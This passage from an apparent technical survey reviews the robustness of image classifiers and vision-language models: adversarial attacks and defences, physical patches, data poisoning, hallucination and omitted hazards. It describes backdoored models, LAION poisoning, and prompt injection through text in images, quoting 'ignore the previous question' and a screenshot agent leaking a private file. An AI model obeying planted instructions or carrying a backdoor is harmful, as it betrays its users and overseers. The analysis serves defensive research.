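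A newer explanation is that networks assign far too many images to each class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which such images vary. For small photographs with 3,072 values, the estimate was about 3,060 for an ordinary network, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. If the images a network classifies as cats extend in nearly every direction, almost any picture of a dog is close to one of them. The result for CLIP was similar, and the set of images it matched to a string of random letters was about as large as the sets it matched to real descriptions.

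Across 18 networks, the ones with smaller regions were harder to attack. Training against attacks could change both region size and robustness, so this correlation does not show that shrinking the regions would make a network robust. The samples also began as random noise, which varies in every direction, so the figure of 3,060 directions may partly reflect the starting points. A second method, which gives only a lower bound, still found at least 500 directions.

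### Training on attacked images

The standard defence is adversarial training, which attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. It chooses the weights θ by solving:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the change δ that raises the loss ℓ most while altering no pixel value by more than ε. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower that worst loss. Group DRO has the same structure as adversarial training, but uses the worst group of images instead of the worst version of each image. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so programs approximate it by changing the image in several small steps that each raise the loss. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson,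 Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that with the usual ten steps, one round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary round.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares how well defended models withstand AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10 photographs, which measure 32 by 32 pixels, and lets the attacks change each colour value in a pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. The table shows how the scores changed over time, up to the April 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard.

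| Year | Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2018 | Adversarial (Madry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | With extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | With extra images and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | With 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | With 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

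Progress has slowed since the 2024 entry by Bartoldson and colleagues. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% robust accuracy with a different type of network, trained for five times as long as their basic version. They ran AutoAttack themselves, and the model was not on the leaderboard in April 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the 2024 model first. After more than a decade of work, the best models get about a quarter of these tiny images wrong under attack, and robust accuracy is considerably lower on tests with more classes.

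### Defences that fail tailored tests

Robust accuracy is the share of images for which no change within the limit makes the model fail. Testers can only report the share for which their attacks found no such change. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, every reported score is an upper bound that a better attack could lower.

Many defences have seemed to work only because the attacks used to test them failed. Most attacks in AutoAttack follow the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to each pixel. If a defence makes the gradient flat or misleading, the attack fails to find the images that fool the model, even though they still exist. A fair test therefore needs attacks designed for the particular defence.

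MeanSparse, for example, removes small variations in a trained network's features. With MeanSparse added, the model that led the leaderboard in 2024 reached 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have been a record. The removal step had blocked the gradients that the attack relies on. Testers then gave the attack a smooth approximation of that step, and accuracy fell to 73.10%. The leaderboard lists similar corrections for other defenses added to existing models.

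| Addition | Under AutoAttack | Under a tailored test | Same model without the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the 2024 leader | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 model | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| A "neural ODE" layer on a 2021 model | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

In all three cases, the corrected score is lower than the score of the model without the addition. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the unmodified models may not have faced equally tailored attacks, and a gap of half a point could be chance. But the claimed improvements have disappeared. The score for another defence, which kept only the strongest responses in each layer, fell from 18.5% to 7.4%, and a different model with the same defence scored 0.16% in a tailored test.

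Adversarial training has lasted better because it doesn't depend on hiding anything from the attacker. A developer considering buying a newer defence should ask who has tried to break it and whether those people knew how it worked.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models rarely mention how accurate the same network would have been without the defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates the difference in accuracy for 186 models from RobustBench. The table gives the average loss of accuracy on ordinary images, in percentage points.

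| Test | Models | Compared with the best ordinary model | Compared with the same or a similar network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, limit 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, limit 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the fairer measure of how much accuracy the defence loses, because the best ordinary models often have better designs or much more training data, but it is approximate. Of the 184 models that Bunzel could match to an ordinary network, 94 had no published figure for their exact design, so he used the figure for a related design. On CIFAR-100, only ten matches were exact, and the average loss for those was 14.0 points. Even exact matches are somewhat uncertain. The benchmark uses 96.0% as the ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy of one common network, while RobustBench lists 94.78% for the same design. Differences of one or two points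 between models therefore mean little. The ImageNet result is the most dependable, since all 30 matches were exact.

These averages include old models, and newer ones lose less accuracy. The 2024 leader is only about one point less accurate than RobustBench's undefended model, although the leader is a much larger network. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has 95.19% accuracy on ordinary images and 69.71% under attack. The overall trend still fits the argument of Ilyas and colleagues that robust models don't use some patterns that were useful.

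Whether the loss of accuracy on ordinary images is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur. The robust ImageNet models average 73.1% on ordinary images and 46.7% under attack. If their undefended counterparts score 81.6% and 0%, and a share *a* of images come from an attacker, the robust models give more correct answers only when 46.7*a* is greater than 8.5(1 − *a*), meaning *a* is above 15%. Few systems face so many attacks. A hospital that nobody attacks would make more mistakes with a robust model, but such a model can still be the right choice where an attacker's chosen error would do much more harm than an ordinary one.

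### Would larger models solve the problem?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted formulas to the results. The formulas helped them match the previous record with 20% less training computation. But the formulas also predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, however much computation anyone used. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Their best model used a little over 10²¹ operations, so this estimate extrapolates the trend by a factor of nearly a billion, and the exact figures deserve little trust.

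The researchers showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best model, and estimated that people would also score only about 90%. Some of the altered images no longer looked like their original class. In a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, a change of 8/255 can apparently be enough that people no longer call a horse a horse. The study was small, but it suggests that a perfect score is the wrong target, because a model that kept the original label for such an image would disagree with people.

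In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust models have learned to classify images as people do, as results like this might suggest. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two of four robust ImageNet models confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

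Each of the four models matched individual people's choices in 48.6% to 51.3% of cases, while the majority of other participants matched them about 86% of the time. The average across the models had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two models compared in each case must agree with the person's choice. The experiment shows that no model was clearly closer to people than the rest, and that people agreed with each other about such odd images.

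Seventeen other robust models provide better evidence because the researchers had not used them to make the pictures. Their classifications matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. Robust models therefore share some of people's category boundaries, but a model that resists tiny changes can still have boundaries that differ from people's.

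### Guarantees against small changes

Some methods can prove that no change to an image within a certain distance alters the model's answer. The proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, so no new attack can defeat the defence without exceeding that distance.

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), works with almost any classifier. The program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most common classes have probabilities *p_A* and *p_B* under that noise, the answer cannot change within the radius:

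$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It gives 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof works because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily, so the vote can't change abruptly between them. In the example, if an attacker moves the image a distance of 0.3, the leading class's share of the vote, which starts at 90%, can't fall below 75%. At a distance of 0.64, it could fall to 50% and tie with the other class, so the guarantee ends there.

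The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a 224 by 224 colour image, a radius of 0.64 allows a change of only 0.4 brightness steps per value if the attacker changes every value equally. The limit of 4/255 in the linear example corresponds to a distance of about 6.1, nearly ten times that radius. A sticker that changes 7,500 values by half their range has a distance of 43.

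More noise extends the guarantee but makes the images harder to classify. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 127 brightness steps, so the network must be trained on very noisy images. The program must also estimate the probabilities from a finite number of copies. Even if all 1,000 of 1,000 copies gave the same answer, the largest radius it could guarantee with 99.9% confidence would be about 1.2. Classifying 1,000 copies of every frame is also too slow for most cars.

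Other methods calculate how much a change to the pixels could alter each layer's output. One RobustBench model has a proven accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AutoAttack could lower its accuracy only to 32.64%, so the proof underestimates the model's accuracy under attack by at most 0.4 percentage points. But the model classifies just 44.73% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 93.68% for the top model on the leaderboard. In this case, the guarantee causes far more errors than the attacks it prevents are likely to.

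### Altered signs and printed patches

An attacker in the street can't set pixel values directly. A sticker on a sign has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, and a printer can't reproduce every colour. But the change can be large and visible, as long as nobody acts on it.

For *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier they attacked then gave the wrong label they had chosen in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car. This classifier was a research network trained on road signs, without the maps or other sensors that a production car may have. For *Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020), researchers printed a pattern on clothing to hide its wearer from a person detector. The pattern worked in 74% of digital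 tests and 57% of tests with real clothing.

Patterns designed against older detectors don't necessarily work on newer models. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM Era* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) tested eleven current models on photographs of people wearing such patterns. The models still found the person in at least 95% of the 41 test images. An attacker therefore probably needs access to the current model or a similar one, and a software update may make the attack fail.

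Field tests remain scarce, and many attacks described as physical have never been tried in front of a camera. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, includes a table of 14 physical attacks on vision models. The table lists "real-world data" as the test material for only four, none later than 2021, and simulators or existing image collections for most of the others. It somewhat undercounts real-world tests, because its entry for the stop-sign study names two datasets and omits the drive-by test.

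#### Detectors and vision-language models compared

Liang and colleagues tested whether replacing an object detector with a small vision-language model (VLM) makes a system harder to attack. They compared six detectors with five VLMs of up to about 3 billion weights, small enough to run on a robot or vehicle. They used full access to each model's weights to design a separate patch for it, then digitally placed that patch on the person in each photograph. The patch was half as wide as the shorter side of the person's bounding box, so the head and limbs stayed visible.

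A plain grey square can also hide a person by covering them, so the researchers counted only images in which the model still found the person behind a grey square of the same size as the patch. The table shows, for eight of the eleven models, the share of those images in which the patch made the model fail. The "no box" columns give the share in which the model produced no box.

| Model | Type | Ordinary photographs: failed | No box | Street scenes from Waymo: failed | No box |
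|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Detector | 78.3% | 72.8% | 86.1% | 81.5% |
| YOLO-World | Detector with text input | 18.2% | 15.6% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| GDINO-Base | Detector with text input | 54.9% | 29.9% | 40.2% | 1.4% |
| InternVL3-2B | VLM | 57.7% | 56.7% | 35.4% | 4.6% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | VLM | 55.2% | 53.4% | 15.4% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | VLM | 20.1% | 0% | 39.7% | 0% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | VLM | 14.3% | 0% | 5.8% | 0% |
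| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | VLM | 9.2% | 0.7% | 9.6% | 0% |

The gap between the best and worst models within each type is far larger than the gap between the two types, so switching to a VLM is not a defence in itself. How a model fails depends largely on its output format. InternVL3 and PaliGemma begin their answer with a special token that marks the start of a box, and the patch can suppress that token. The other three VLMs write coordinates as ordinary text and almost always give a box, so the attack can only move it, sometimes onto the patch itself.

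Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box more dangerous than a missing one, because downstream software can detect that the model has returned nothing. This holds for a robot that already has information that a person is present. But a car's software can't tell a missing box from an empty road, and a box in the wrong place might at least make the car slow down.

The ranking is also fragile. MiniCPM-V 4.6 looks like the safest model, but its failure rate rose from 9.2% to 42.7% when the researchers kept the same patch and rephrased the request to "identify the person". MiniCPM-V 4.6 and InternVL3 also found few pedestrians in the Waymo scenes before the attack, so their results there are based on 366 and 305 of the 999 images. The researchers did not print any of the patches or test an attacker without access to the weights. Their figures are therefore for a well-informed attacker, and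 a printed patch would probably succeed less often.

A system can reduce the risk by checking the camera's output against a source the patch doesn't affect. A map may record that the junction has a stop sign, and a radar can register a person whatever is printed on their shirt. Researchers have attacked systems that combine cameras with lidar, so a second sensor makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

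### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker can also interfere before the model is in use. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training images so that the finished model makes mistakes. A backdoor is a more selective form: the model works normally unless the image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built a road-sign classifier that mistook stop signs with a certain sticker for speed-limit signs.

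A backdoor is a shortcut that an attacker has planted in a model. It is harder to find than a natural shortcut because the trigger never appears in the developer's test images, so the model's accuracy on them looks normal. Anyone who downloads a trained model takes on this risk without having seen the training data.

Collections of web images are particularly exposed to poisoning, since many consist only of links, and the image at a link can change. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues estimated that they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. More recently, researchers have planted backdoors in models that locate objects from a written request, although Liang and colleagues note that these tests were digital.

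Defences apply at different stages:

- **Before training:** record where images came from, and compare each download with a stored checksum so that a swapped picture fails the check.
- **During training:** look for images whose features differ from the rest of their class, which may share a trigger.
- **After training:** search for a small pattern that sends many different images to one class, or retrain the model on trusted images to weaken the link.

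The checksum is easy to compute and reliable, but it can't detect that an image was poisoned before it was first collected. The other methods depend on assumptions about the trigger, such as that it is small or that poisoned images stand out. An attacker who knows the defence can try to violate these assumptions, as with defences against adversarial examples. No test can show that a model has no backdoor, so a developer of a safety-critical system has good reason to prefer data and models with a documented origin.

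### Are small-change tests realistic?

Critics object that the standard test doesn't resemble any real threat. In the test, the attacker has the model's weights and controls every pixel, but can't make any change that people might notice. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover or remove the sign. For cars, this objection is largely right, and a score at 8/255 is a poor measure of their security.

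It is much weaker when the attacker supplies the image file. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter controls every pixel, and the picture has to stay recognisable to its audience. Even then, the attacker usually lacks the model's weights and doesn't need to keep each pixel change within 8/255.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on visibly altered images, including photographs under semi-transparent geometric patterns, without using the models' weights. Under one of the strongest patterns, six people still recognised more than 93% of the objects, while most of the models compared with them failed much more often.

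Larger models and training sets helped only slowly. Each tenfold increase in training images lowered the attacks' average success rate by 3.2 percentage points. The largest training set had about 18,000 times as many images as the smallest, which corresponds to a drop of only 13 or 14 points. Some of that drop probably came from model size, since models trained on more data also tended to be larger. The average also includes natural corruptions and changes of artistic style, so it doesn't purely measure security. When the researchers trained a network on some of the geometric patterns, it became robust to new shapes but not to new colours.

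Another objection is that the worst case may be irrelevant when there is no attacker. If one in a million small random changes causes an error, the image fails a worst-case test, although camera noise would almost never produce that change. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that a model's answer stays correct under random changes, using 229 models. In most cases, adversarial training improved this probability more than methods designed for the purpose, so it can be useful even without an attacker. But a developer who is worried only about noise can get much of the same protection from those other methods, which kept higher accuracy on ordinary images.

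In these studies, researchers attacked their own copies of models, usually with more knowledge than an outsider would have. None of the studies documents a real attack on a system in use. The small-change test is still useful for checking claims of security, because a defence that fails against an attacker who can change brightness by only a few steps is unlikely to stop one without that limit. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, so a company that expects people to tamper with road signs needs to test its cars on altered signs.

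## Do vision-language models solve these problems?

A vision-language model (VLM) answers in free-form text, so nobody has to decide in advance which objects it can name. This helps with unfamiliar objects, but it also causes new errors because much of what a VLM has learned comes from text.

### How an image enters a language model

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a VLM into an image encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. A common type of encoder cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 squares, and the encoder turns each one into a list of numbers called a visual token. The connecting mechanism lets the language model use these visual tokens together with the question's tokens, which are words or parts of words.

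The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. If *v* stands for the visual tokens, *q* for the question and *t* for the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is:

$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid q, v) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}, q, v)$$

Many language models learn to predict text before they are connected to an image encoder. Such a model can complete the sentence "A dog has four..." without any image. Suppose its knowledge of dogs makes "four legs" 10,000 times as likely as "five legs", and a picture of a five-legged dog favours "five" by 1,000 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the combined odds are still 10 to 1 for "four". A network doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but the example shows how a strong expectation can outweigh clear visual evidence. In most scenes such expectations are useful, as when a model infers that the legs visible under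 a parked van belong to a person.

### The case for VLMs

A user can ask a VLM to look for a mattress on a motorway without training it on new images. In a small demonstration in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) pasted a star onto chest images and asked four general VLMs to describe everything they saw. The VLMs reported the star in 79% to 96% of cases, whereas a detector trained only to find lung nodules has no output for a star.

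VLMs can also use context. A ball rolling into the road suggests a child may follow, and a model trained on text about such situations could slow down before the child appears. The best measured gain in driving is Alpamayo 2's large lead over older models on the rare scenes that Wagner and colleagues collected. Unlike the older models, Alpamayo 2 writes out its reasoning, but its training data and design also differ, so written reasoning may explain only part of the lead.

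### Objects that aren't there

A VLM hallucinates when it writes something that the image does not support. In *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026) sort hallucinations into invented content, wrong descriptions of visible things, misread text, wrong counts and other errors. In one example, a model answering a question about a blue banner in a photograph mentions a fraction and an equation with a negative sign, and most annotators marked that passage as a hallucination.

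The objects that VLMs invent often fit the scene. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Li, Du and colleagues asked early VLMs yes-or-no questions about absent objects. The models were especially likely to say yes when the object often appears alongside those in the picture. For example, a picture of a dining table might lead a model to report a fork that isn't there.

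Shin's study showed four later VLMs 11 images without an added star or disc. GPT-4o still claimed an artificial object in four of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two, GPT-4o mini in one and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. The prompt asked for "anything unexpected or artificial", which probably encouraged such claims. None of the models invented an object when asked to count ribs. Eleven images are too few for a reliable rate, and none of these studies measured how often the strongest models of 2026 invent objects.

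### Familiar pictures with one detail changed

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used image generators to add one leg to pictures of 23 birds and 68 mammals. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet how many legs each animal had. All five models had correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures, but on the altered ones their average accuracy was 1.0% for birds and 2.5% for mammals. Across seven kinds of image, including logos, flags and chessboards, their average accuracy was 17%, and about 76% of their answers matched the familiar version of the picture.

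Newer models still make this mistake. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images that differ in one countable detail, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They tested 16 models, including two closed models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which is its maker's most capable. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% and 47.5%. An open model, Gemma 4 31B, did best on the altered images, with 64.6%.

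Most wrong answers on altered images gave the usual number. These made up 39.1% of all answers, while other wrong numbers made up 11.4%. Models also did worse when a part was missing than when there was an extra one, giving the usual number for about 65% of images in the first case and 22% to 36% in the second. This is a bad sign for inspection work, where the task is often to notice a missing bolt or guard rail.

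The human score of 97.5% on the altered images is the accuracy of the majority answer from 25 people, who each saw an image for a few seconds. If each person were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Comparing this score with a single answer from a model therefore exaggerates the human advantage, though the score does show that the altered details were visible.

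#### Where the wrong answer comes from

Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the names in their questions with general words, such as "animal" for "parrot", and the results hardly changed. Recognising the animal in the picture was apparently enough for the models to give its usual number of ears or legs, even without its name. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. The models' attention to those parts was lower when they answered wrongly, and increasing it inside the network helped. The encoder had often captured the extra leg, but the language model made too little use of that information.

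Telling the models that some images had unrealistic counts raised accuracy slightly again, to 53.8%. The researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning in the main test. Switching it on for four open models added 3.8 points on average. They did not test GPT-5.6 Luna or Sonnet 5 with reasoning on, so those models might do considerably better in normal use.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably fix the problem. In the 2025 study, accuracy rose to about 40% as models wrote more reasoning, then fell as the reasoning got even longer. Models may write more about images that are harder for them, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that extra reasoning causes errors.

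### Right answers without the image, and negation

The usual answer to a question about an ordinary picture is also the correct one, so a test made only of such pictures can't show whether a model uses them. In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) asked models questions from several benchmarks without the images. Gemini Pro, a model of the time, still got 42.9% right on MMMU, a collection of college-level questions about images, where random guessing would get about a quarter right.

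A hospital could run the same check before it buys a VLM. If the model answers 60% of the test questions correctly with the scans and 43% without them, the scans account for only 17 points. The rest comes from general knowledge, clues in the wording and lucky guesses, which won't help with a patient whose scan is unusual.

VLMs can also have trouble with negation. Captions usually describe what a picture contains, so an encoder trained on them rarely needs to learn what "no" or "without" means. "A platform with a guard rail" and "a platform without a guard rail" differ by only one word. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues found that CLIP-type encoders often performed at about chance level on questions with negated captions. Training on artificial captions containing negations raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 28%.

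Those results apply mainly to encoders that match images with captions. VLMs that write answers seem to handle at least simple negations better. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) asks two questions about each object: whether the image contains it and whether the image does *not* contain it. GPT-4o answered 92% of these questions correctly on ordinary images, and since half were negative, it got at least 84% of the negative ones right. Neither study covers frontier models from 2026 or longer instructions with several negations.

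### Objects that models tend to miss

OODBench tests VLMs on out-of-distribution images. Such images are difficult to identify because developers rarely publish their training data, and a model trained on billions of web images has no clear list of known classes. Lin and colleagues therefore looked for objects that are incidental to a scene or have an unusual form. They used two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each image matched the name of an object in it. Pairs of images and names that both models scored as poor matches went into the hard set, and those that only one model scored as poor went into the easier set. The images came from two general collections and two driving datasets. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, 18,000 of them hard.

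All ten VLMs tested did much worse on the hard set than on ordinary images. GPT-4o's score fell from 92.0% to 65.1%, an unspecified version of Gemini's from 91.1% to 63.5%, and InternVL2.5's from 91.7% to 58.5%. Random answers would score 50%, so a model could match GPT-4o's score on the hard set by knowing 30% of the answers and guessing the rest. To match its score on the ordinary images, the model would have to know 84%. On hard questions about street scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset, Llama 3.2 Vision scored 58.9%.

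Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's score on hard images by ten points, to 73.5%. But it lowered GPT-4o's score on ordinary images from 92.0% to 78.1%, and also lowered its score on hard images. The study did not test any closed models from 2026.

The results are good evidence that these VLMs overlook incidental objects. This matters for a car because a pedestrian at the edge of a busy street may be incidental to the scene. The results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of object, because an object that is hard to notice, such as a handbag in the corner of a photograph, may still be common in training data. Choosing images on which two encoders did badly also favors images with small or blurred objects or wrong labels, and people checked only a sample of the images.

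### Hazards that the question leaves out

A VLM may recognise a danger and still not report it because the question was about something else. People do this too. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a gorilla that researchers had added to the scan.

To separate omission from inability, Shin gave models the same material with an open request and with a narrow task. Let *R* be 1 if the model reports the hazard and 0 if it doesn't. The gap for each item is:

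$$\text{gap} = R_{\text{open}} - R_{\text{task}}$$

A model's average gap includes only the items on which it reported the hazard in response to the open request, so a hazard that it can't recognise at all doesn't count as an omission.

In the image experiment, Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to 12 chest images and gave models the narrow task of counting pairs of ribs. In a separate experiment, models read 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a dangerous second finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Their narrow task was to give a detailed work-up of the nodule. Three flagship models later received 24 of these cases. The table shows how often each model reported the star or the second finding.

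| Model | Star, counting ribs | Star, open request | Written finding, narrow task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 96% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 79% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 79% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 0–9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not tested | Not tested | 83–96% |

All seven models reported the written finding in about 100% of cases when given an open request. The ranges for Gemini and Opus include results from a stricter instruction to report only the nodule. GPT-5's result for the ordinary narrow task is based on only nine cases, because in many others it used up its token allowance on reasoning and returned nothing.

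In a repeat of the written test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini completed the assigned nodule work-up in about nine out of ten cases but left out the dangerous finding in about eight out of ten. They would have scored highly on a test that graded only the work-up.

The models left out more when their answers were shorter. When asked no specific question, they always reported the dangerous finding, in answers averaging 1,770 characters. A single narrow question cut the average to 189 characters and the reporting rate to nearly zero. When Shin asked three questions about the nodule, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote longer answers and mentioned the finding in 88% of cases, but the OpenAI models still left it out. A system that has a VLM fill in a fixed form would probably have the same problem, because a form for nodule size has no field for reporting a collapsed lung.

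Shin also tested models on 36 written driving scenes with hazards such as a child entering the road. The four models in the first group mentioned the hazard in 58% to 97% of cases when asked to report the status of the vehicle ahead, but in 8% to 33% when told to report only on that vehicle.

#### Is this a failure or obedience?

A model told to mention nothing except the nodule is following instructions when it leaves out a collapsed lung. Shin answers that human observers also miss things because of the task they are given. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the causes are the same. The written cases stated the dangerous finding in plain words, so those results are evidence only about what models report when the finding is already given to them.

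The reason for the omission matters little to a patient but more to the developer, because a model that can report a hazard may need only a better instruction. Opus 4.8 was much less prone to the problem. It reported the finding in 96% of cases even when the instructions forbade mentioning other findings and said that doing so would count as failure.

The image results are less certain than the written ones. Two of the 12 images were duplicates and two were not X-rays, although removing them did not change the pattern. A star on a lung is unlike any real disease. In a small trial with real X-rays, one model reported an enlarged heart when asked an open question but left it out when asked to count ribs. Shin could not measure how often this happened because the language models used to judge the answers gave judgments that differed too much on real findings. No flagship model took the image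 test, so it is unknown whether Opus 4.8 would be as careful with a scan as with a written report.

### Text and patterns that act as instructions

A VLM processes the user's request and the image as tokens in the same network, and nothing in the basic design guarantees that it will follow instructions only from the request. If a photograph contains the words "ignore the previous question", the model may follow them. An attacker can also try to alter an image so that its visual tokens have a similar effect without any readable text.

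Even harmless text in a picture can affect a model's answer. Vo and colleagues added the name of the brand or animal to their altered pictures, for example "Adidas" above a shoe with four stripes. The models' counting accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points.

The risk is greater when a VLM controls a robot or software. A chatbot that follows an instruction in a photograph gives a bad answer, but a delivery robot that obeys a printed notice might drive into a road. An agent that reads web pages through screenshots could follow instructions on a page and send a private file to whoever wrote them. Li and colleagues' survey of robots and vehicles describes how errors in perception can spread to reasoning, planning and action. They also warn that, in agents with long-term memory, a corrupted record can cause unsafe behaviour repeatedly. For example, a robot that stored a false instruction from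 a sign might act on it long after leaving the street.

Developers can train models to treat text in images as information rather than instructions, but training doesn't guarantee that they will. It is safer to limit what a misled model can do. A separate program could enforce the robot's top speed and keep it out of the road, whatever the VLM writes. An agent could require a person's approval before it sends files or spends money. These limits don't prevent the model from misreading an image, and they help only with actions that somebody thought to restrict.

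### Reducing the errors

**Tying answers to image regions** gives the model less opportunity to answer from memory. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) reports that prompts directing two open models, Qwen 2.5 VL and Kimi-VL, to specific parts of an image could correct their biased answers. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points in the 2025 study of altered pictures, and blurring raised it by 4.3 points in CounterCount. The two studies used different images and models, so the larger gain doesn't show that removal works better. CounterCount also relied on people to mark the regions that mattered, which a system in use would have to find itself.

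A developer can also require the model to draw a box around each object it counts. If the model answers four legs but draws five boxes, a program can flag the conflict. But a model that expects four legs may draw only four boxes even when the image shows five, and the check will miss the error.

**Hallucination detectors** mark the parts of a VLM's answer that the image doesn't support. In the SHROOM-Visions 2026 competition, 27 teams built detectors for answers in English, French, Italian and Chinese. The best systems reached an average intersection over union of 0.51, measured on characters of text instead of areas of an image. If an invented phrase is 60 characters long, a detector that marks 60 characters but starts 20 too late would score 0.5, though it would still alert a reader to the phrase.

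Missing a hallucination completely is more serious. Between 16% and 26% of the test answers, depending on the language, contained no marked hallucination, but the detectors returned no marks for 31% to 46%, so they must have missed every hallucination in some answers. The answers came from people and from open models of roughly 8 to 27 billion weights, so the scores don't show how well detectors would work on a frontier model's errors. This kind of detector also can't flag a hazard that an answer leaves out, because it only marks text that is there.

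**Asking about hazards separately** can catch omissions. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original written cases and GPT-4o mini's narrow reports, and asked it to flag any missing critical finding. GPT-4o mini had left out the dangerous finding in all 24 cases, and Claude caught every omission. By the 3/n rule, the method could still miss up to about 12% of such findings. Claude also worked from text, and might do worse if it had to find the hazard in a scan.

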